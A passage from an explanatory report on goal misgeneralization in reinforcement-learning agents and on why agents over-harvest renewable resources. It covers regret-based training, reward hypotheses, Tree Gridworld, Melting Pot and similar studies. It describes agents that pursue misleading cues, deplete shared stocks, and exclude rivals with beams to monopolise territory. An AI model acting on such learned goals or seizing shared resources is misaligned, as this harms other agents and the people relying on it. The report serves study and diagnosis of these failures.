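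In the light example, suppose 1% of training episodes have a green light and no later reward. An agent that waits whenever the light is green earns only 0.01 less per episode than one that waits only when a later reward is coming. An agent loses about as much if it takes the reward of 1 by mistake once in every 700 steps of waiting. If the figure is 10% of episodes, following the light reduces the return by about 8%, which is much harder to mistake for noise.

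The designer should include false red lights in training as well as false green ones. With only false greens, an agent can earn the full return by waiting when the light is green and the number is 2. That agent would still give up a good reward under a red light. Slight variation in training may also not be enough. Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the corner of a maze, and the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

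When episodes that separate the right rule from the wrong one are rare, they can be sampled more often in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that store levels with high regret, where the agent falls well short of the best possible return, and train on those levels more often. For an agent that follows the light, regret is zero in ordinary episodes, 1 under a false green light and 0.64 under a false red one, so these methods would favor the episodes that expose the wrong rule. They also prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum performs nearly as well as the best policy on any mixture of the available levels.

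With exact calculations of the best possible return, their strongest method avoided goal misgeneralization in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. In keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training when it instead estimated the best possible return from the agent's highest score so far on that level. This estimate can be too low because an agent rarely gets a high score by chance when there are few chests.

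The same problem could arise with waiting. If an agent has always taken the 1 under a false red light, its best and current scores are both 1, so its estimated regret is zero. The method would miss the episode because the agent had never discovered that waiting would earn more. The method could detect a false green light more easily, as long as the agent had taken the 1 there at least once.

These methods also assume that the designer can create separating episodes and that the reward is correct in them.

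### Keeping more than one reward hypothesis

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without any rewards from the new levels. They recorded images from the first 50 steps of 50 of those levels and compared them with rewarded and unrewarded images from training. Their algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

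An agent trained to maximize the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. When a person looked at one example image for each candidate and chose the coin, further training on that candidate raised the figure to 71.70%. Armstrong and colleagues claim to have solved the CoinRun problem, but that is too strong on this evidence. The algorithm is proprietary, and they didn't compare it with an agent trained on randomly placed coins from the start, so it is unclear how close 71.70% is to the best achievable score.

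In the light example, averaging the hypotheses makes the agent cautious. Suppose one hypothesis is that waiting under a green light earns 2 after 20 steps, and the other is that waiting earns whatever the number shows. Under a false green light, waiting is worth 1.64 according to the first hypothesis and 0 according to the second, an average of 0.82. That is less than 1, so the agent takes the 1 and avoids an endless wait. Under a false red light, the average is also 0.82, and the agent gives up a reward it should have waited for. A person would have to identify the right hypothesis to correct this error.

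### Feedback from a language model

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to look for misleading cues. They trained an agent in mazes with cheese near the upper right corner, then gave the model examples of the agent's paths and asked how the agent's goal might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, the model identified that the cheese was always in the same part of the maze.

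They then ran the agent in mazes with cheese in random places and asked the model to choose the better path from each of about 1,800 pairs. They used these choices to train a new reward function, which they used for the last third of the agent's training in the original mazes. They compared this agent with one that kept the ordinary reward, using ten different sizes for the region where the cheese could appear. The new reward improved test performance at seven sizes and made no difference at the other three.

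The new reward did not help when the cheese was always in exactly the same place. It could penalize going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but the cheese was never elsewhere in the original mazes. If a green light comes with a payoff in every training episode, a better reward function would also have no mistakes to penalize.

The model correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but it solved only 10% of mazes. This suggests a language model could help a designer find cues like the light, although the designer would still need episodes in which the cue was wrong.

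### Which rule training favours

When two rules earn the same return, which one an agent learns depends on its network, the training method and the order of its experiences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this with agents that learned to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. After training, they tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects.

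Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in another maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so a designer can't assume that the same kind of cue will dominate in every task.

Brown and Young also found that features learned early kept their influence after later training on something else, and that a familiar feature could stop the agent from learning about a new one. They explain this with a model that gives each feature a value. An object's total value $v$ is the sum of its features' values, and the agent pursues it with probability

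$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}.$$

In a simplified version of the model, training on a goal raises the values of its features until they add up to a fixed target. The table applies this to the light example, assuming a target of 4. "Payoff" means the number that shows a reward worth waiting for.

| Training | Value of light | Value of payoff | Waits for green alone | Waits for payoff alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
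| Both cues together | 2 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Both together, light learned three times as fast | 3 | 1 | 95% | 73% |
| Light alone, then both together | 4 | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| Light alone, then payoff alone | 4 | 4 | 98% | 98% |

If the agent learns about the light first, the total has already reached its target when the number appears, so the agent learns nothing about the number. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". Training on the payoff alone fixes this but leaves the light's value unchanged, so the agent still waits under a green light when no reward is coming. To reduce the light's value, training has to include green lights with no reward.

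Brown and Young fitted their full model only to agents with one training stage, and it also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order probably has a smaller effect in general than it does in the table. They used one type of network and one algorithm, and trained only one agent for each training sequence.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that predicts training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. They observed sudden transitions of this kind in a small grid environment. If following the light is simpler, an agent might learn that rule first. When the light is always right, the rule has no regret, so the theory gives no reason to expect the agent to replace it later. Abdel Sadek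 and colleagues found that much longer training made agents only slightly more robust in the maze with the dish.

### Is it really a goal?

One objection is that the word "goal" is too strong for these agents. A network that has learned to do nothing when certain pixels are green need not want the light to be green or represent it as something to achieve. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that more than one goal can often explain the same behaviour, and Brown and Young model preferences as little more than sums of feature values.

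The word can still be useful as a summary that predicts new choices. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's choices, then used the scores to predict which object it would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. An agent that had stopped working in unfamiliar mazes would not have had such consistent preferences.

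The distinction also affects how a designer should train the agent. If the agent can't recognize a new shade of green, it needs more varied examples of green lights. But if it waits for any green light, getting better at recognizing green would make it wait more reliably even when no reward is coming. It needs examples in which the light is green and waiting brings no reward.

A lever that turns the light green could test whether the green light is a goal for the agent or only a cue it reacts to. The lever must not affect the later reward, and the agent must already know how to use levers for other purposes. If the agent only reacts to the light, it will wait when the light happens to be green but will have no particular tendency to pull the lever. If it regularly pulls the lever and then waits for a reward that never comes, calling the green light its goal predicts behavior that a simple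 reaction to the light does not.

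## Why do agents over-harvest a resource that would regrow?

How much of a fish stock or forest an agent leaves behind determines how much grows back, whereas in the 1-or-2 example, waiting doesn't change the size of the later reward. Restraint means leaving an available reward alone so that more will be available later.

Suppose a fish stock can hold at most 100 units. If $x$ units remain after a harvest, then before the next step the stock grows by

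$$0.2\,x\left(1-\frac{x}{100}\right).$$

Growth is slow when few fish remain to breed and when the stock is almost full. It is fastest at $x = 50$, where it adds 5 units per step. An agent that starts with a full stock can therefore take 50 units immediately and then 5 per step forever. This plan is worth $50 + 5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than taking all 100 at once only if γ exceeds about 0.91. At γ = 0.99, the plan is worth 545.

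Holding the stock at 50 gives the largest steady harvest, but an agent that discounts future rewards should keep less. A fish is worth leaving only while the growth it adds outweighs the loss from discounting. The best stock level is about 47 at γ = 0.99 and about 22 at γ = 0.9. In the second case, the agent first takes 78 units, then about 3.5 per step, for a total value of 109. The agent should take everything only if γ is below about 0.83, so steep discounting does not explain why a lone agent trained at γ = 0.99 would empty this stock.

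### When growth slows down

Suppose the growth rate falls from 0.2 to 0.05 while the agent is holding the stock at 50. The stock then grows by only 1.25 units per step, so an agent that keeps harvesting 5 units per step empties it in 13 steps. The table compares the value of three responses, counted from the first harvest after the change.

| Response | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep taking 5 per step | 47 | 58 |
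| Cut the harvest to 1.25 per step | 25 | 125 |
| Take everything at once | 51 | 51 |

At γ = 0.99, the agent loses more than half of the available value by keeping its old quota. At γ = 0.95, it should empty the stock even faster than that quota does, because the fish population never grows by more than 5% per step, which is too little to make up for the discount. An empty stock therefore doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake, since emptying it can also be the correct response to worse conditions.

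Training may not have determined which rule the agent follows. "Take 5 units" and "take whatever exceeds 50" produce the same harvests as long as the growth rate is 0.2 and the stock is at 50. After the change, the second rule cuts the harvest to 1.25 without any further learning. It is also safer in the original conditions. If an accident reduced the stock to 45, a fixed quota of 5 would exceed growth at every step and empty the stock in about 90 steps. An agent following the second rule would stop fishing until the stock recovered.

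### An agent that harvests too well

The resource can also stay the same while the agent gets better at harvesting it. In Flower, one of the games in *Superstition in the Network*, seeds worth nothing grow into flowers worth up to 10 points. After the agent picks a flower, a new one starts to grow as soon as the agent moves away. The best policy is to let every flower mature.

During training, the agent's score rose as it learned where the flowers were. It then found a circuit through all of them and became so fast that the flowers had no time to grow, so its score fell. The following figures show how this can happen if a flower is worth nothing for 20 steps and then gains a point every three steps until it reaches 10.

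| Steps per circuit | Points per flower | Points per step from each flower |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 35 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Speeding up from 100 steps to 50 doubles the agent's income, and further speed destroys it.

The trained agents averaged 229 points. Five of the six planning programs, which search ahead using a model of the game, averaged between 299 and 605. According to the paper, some planners may have done well only because they collected slowly, like the untrained agent. The paper's explanation for the agent's decline is based on the training curve and replays. Slowing down a trained agent would test it directly, since the agent's score should rise if the explanation is correct.

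Shah and colleagues observed a more severe collapse in Tree Gridworld. The agent earns 1 for each tree it chops in a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. With $n$ trees left, the chance that a new one appears on a given step is

$$0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}.$$

The chance of regrowth is 29% with nine trees, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The agent learns continuously, without episodes or a separate test phase, so it never gets a fresh grid after clearing one.

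At first the agent acted randomly and seldom chopped anything, so the grid usually stayed full. Its reward rose as it improved, and then it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the grid it was learning in. It then got hardly any reward for a long time because new trees were so rare. If every copy was empty, a tree would appear in one of them only about every 3,900 steps. The agent eventually learned to spare the last few trees, and later to chop readily only when at least seven were standing. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the chance of regrowth in an empty grid to zero, and the agent never recovered.

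Sparing the last tree is easily worthwhile at γ = 0.99. If the agent leaves the grid alone, the grid reaches seven trees after about 38 steps on average, and from then on the agent can chop about 0.26 trees per step. Ignoring walking time, the discounted return from waiting is about 18, compared with 1 for chopping the last tree immediately.

The agents showed early restraint in both games only because they were bad at reaching the flowers and trees. They therefore formed their value estimates when plenty was always left after a harvest. Once they harvested quickly, those estimates no longer held, and the agents had little experience of scarcity from which to correct them.

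Shah and colleagues classify the collapse as goal misgeneralization, because the agent's experience up to that point fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". A simpler description is that the agent's estimates were out of date. Either way, a designer could start some training runs with only one or two trees, so that the agent experiences scarcity before it is skilled enough to cause it. The designer could also track the number of trees along with the reward, because stopping training at the first peak in reward would keep a policy that was about to clear the forest.

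### Why restraint stops paying in a group

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) compares lone agents with groups. The agents collect apples, and the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares. The chance is 10% per step with more than four apples nearby, 5% with three or four, and 1% with one or two. An area with no apples stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps.

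A lone agent on a small map learned a nearly optimal sustainable policy, even though random play there sometimes removed every apple. The default discount factor was 0.99. The algorithm could therefore learn restraint when the agent kept all the benefits.

Groups of agents using the same algorithm behaved differently. For about 900 episodes, they wandered and collected the apples they came across, and apples remained plentiful. Then they became efficient at collecting apples and used them up by about halfway through each episode. At the low point, around episode 1,500, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting randomly.

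An agent that leaves some of a resource to regrow risks losing it to other agents. Suppose that, in the fish example, each of the other agents has a 2% chance per step of taking the whole remaining stock. With four others and γ = 0.99, the combined discount factor is $0.99 \times 0.98^4$, or 0.913, so holding the stock at 50 is still slightly better than taking all 100. With five others, the factor is 0.895, and taking everything is better than holding the stock at 50. With nine, the factor is 0.825, and taking everything is better than any level of restraint.

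Other agents usually take a little at a time, but the incentive is similar. An agent that spares an apple gives up the whole reward for eating it but shares the regrowth with everyone. Perolat and colleagues add that a single agent that understood the problem still couldn't prevent the collapse by holding back alone. Over-harvesting may then be its best response to the others, even though every agent would earn more if they all held back. Training it with a higher γ would not help much, because the hazard comes from the other agents.

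### Sustainable harvests without patience

The groups in Perolat and colleagues' experiment recovered. Each agent had a beam that, for 25 steps, removed any agent it hit, and agents began to use it when apples were scarce. As they used it more, the harvest rose slightly above its original level, because fewer agents were collecting at any moment and the apples had time to regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended.

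Much of the improvement came from having fewer agents in play, although an observer who looked only at the apples would conclude that the agents had learned patience. The apples could disappear again if a change to the environment made the beam less effective.

Some agents did learn restraint once they could keep others out. In one experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It guarded a small territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others, who generally exhausted the rest of the map. When all the agents had beams, maps with walled, single-entrance regions produced much more inequality than open maps. The first agent to learn how to defend a region could take most of the reward for a long time. On a map where one region was more fertile, the other agents never caught up.

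Exclusion can therefore restore the conditions under which a lone agent learns restraint, but the benefit may go mainly to whoever controls the territory.

### Agents that care about each other's rewards

McKee, Gemp and colleagues changed the agents' goals in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In their game, HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches, and a patch dies when an agent takes its last apple. They trained populations of 30 agents, with five playing in each episode.

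Each agent had a target for how reward should be divided, expressed as an angle. The angle compares the average reward of the others, $\bar r_{\text{others}}$, with the agent's own reward $r$:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{\text{others}}}{r}\right).$$

A target of 0° is selfish, 45° aims for equal rewards, and 90° is fully altruistic. Training subtracted a penalty from each agent's reward, proportional to the gap between its target angle and its actual angle. In the table, an equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same reward.

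| Population | Total return | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 |

The altruistic populations earned the most in total, but a few agents collected most of the apples while the rest held back. The agents that held back weren't patient in the usual sense, because they didn't collect a larger reward later.

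McKee and colleagues favour mixed populations, which had a median return of 27.8, compared with 15.8 for uniform ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because the two groups covered different targets. At 45°, the only average target they shared, the gap in total return was within the variation between populations. The best mixed population was at 75°, where there was no uniform population to compare it with.

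In one mixed population, agents with more altruistic targets were less likely to take the last apple in a patch. They also stayed farther from other agents, which prevented several agents from stripping the same patch.

Being able to punish each other did not stop selfish agents from over-harvesting. HarvestPatch has a beam that reduces its user's reward by 1 and its target's by 50. The selfish agents used it heavily at first, then learned to stop. A likely reason is that the punisher gives up reward to use the beam, while the whole group shares any benefit. In Perolat and colleagues' game, by contrast, an agent that removed a rival could take the rival's apples.

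### Restraint among strangers

An agent that has learned restraint in one group may later join a different group. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests for this kind of change. Agents train together in a game and then play the same game with unfamiliar partners, without further learning. In some tests, the unfamiliar partners are a minority. In others, they are the majority, and the trained agents have to fit in with their habits. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved as it does. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the principle of testing agents in a familiar game with new partners.

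In three of the games, called Commons Harvest, apples stop growing in a patch if agents pick them all. One map is open, one has rooms that a single agent can defend, and one has rooms that take two agents to defend. The maps therefore differ in how easily agents can protect the apples they leave unpicked.

Leibo and colleagues also trained selfish agents directly with the test partners, expecting them to reach roughly the best achievable score. On the open Commons Harvest map, these agents did not always score highest, even though no other agents had trained with those partners. The researchers explain that selfish maximization fails where cooperation is necessary. When several selfish agents harvest the same patch, knowing their partners does not guarantee them the highest score.

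Agents that shared their rewards in training had the opposite weakness. In two coordination games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, some of them scored as well as selfish agents during training but closer to random with new partners. They had met only cooperators, so uncooperative partners could exploit them. A greedy group could exploit a restrained harvester in the same way, by taking the apples it leaves. An agent trained among greedy partners could instead empty patches that its new partners would have preserved.

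Across all the games, reward-sharing agents did worse on average than selfish ones, but they usually left their partners better off. In Clean Up, where agents have to leave an orchard to clean the river that keeps it productive, only reward-sharing agents learned to do significantly better than random. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to adjust how cooperative they are to suit their partners. Training with a wide range of partners should help if it includes both greedy and restrained ones and the agent can observe which kind it is facing.

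### Taking turns and controlling access

Agents can also coordinate without caring about each other's rewards. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) simulated fisheries with up to 64 agents. Each agent knew only its own past actions and rewards, not the size of the stock or what the other agents did. The researchers then showed every agent the same repeating sequence of numbers. The sequence was unrelated to the fish, but agents could use it like a calendar to take turns fishing or give the stock time to recover.

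The signal raised the group's total earnings by 258% on average and by 3,306% in the most favourable case. Given this spread, a few fisheries that had previously earned almost nothing may account for much of the average. The signal also widened the range of conditions in which fishing was sustainable by 46% on average. But this depends on all agents seeing the same signal. If the signal were off by a few steps for some agents, they might fish during the recovery period even though they were as patient as before.

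Another option is to control access centrally. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to distribute a shared pool among four people. Each person could keep their allocation or return some of it, and every unit returned added 2.4 units to the pool, up to a fixed maximum. The agent gave less or nothing to people who returned little, but usually only for a short time.

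Under the trained agent, the players' gains were about 150% higher than under the best of three fixed rules. Giving everyone equal shares usually led to a rapid collapse. Allocating in proportion to past returns kept 60% of games going until the last round, but never with all four players still taking part. With the trained agent, 65% of games reached the last round, and more than half of those still had all four players. Brief exclusion gave people a reason to contribute and a chance to rejoin. Since the players were human, the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning harvesters would respond the same way.

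Giving agents more information does not always prevent over-harvesting. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, Barfuss and Mann (2021) found cases in which learners that saw only part of the environment's state harvested a renewable resource better, or overcame a conflict between individual and group interests. But partial observation could also produce what they call catastrophic cycles in learning, so hiding information is not a reliable fix either.

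### Finding out why a stock ran out

An agent can empty a stock because it discounts the future too steeply, has learned a fixed quota or is responding sensibly to greedy partners. The empty stock looks the same in each case, but testing a frozen policy alone and then with different partners can separate the causes. The answers below are for the fish example at γ = 0.99, with an agent that can see the stock, the growth rate and what others have taken.

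| Test | Better choice | Possible reason for a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, stock starts at 20 | Take nothing for about seven steps | Follows a fixed quota |
| Alone, growth rate falls to 0.05 | Cut the harvest to about 1.25 per step | Ignores the growth rate |
| Alone, can harvest twice as fast | Keep the same average harvest | Relied on its own slowness |
| Partners take everything that is left | Take as much as possible | Holds back out of habit |
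| Partners spare the stock as long as the agent does | Hold back | Expects every partner to be greedy |

These tests also suit language-model agents that share a resource, such as a budget or a limited number of calls to a service. The prompt can state the stock and the growth rate, and the experimenter can separately ask the model to calculate the largest harvest the stock can sustain. If the model answers correctly but harvests more than that when acting alone, it understands regrowth but fails to use that knowledge. If it over-harvests only in a group, the experimenter should check how much its partners were taking before concluding that the model lacks patience.
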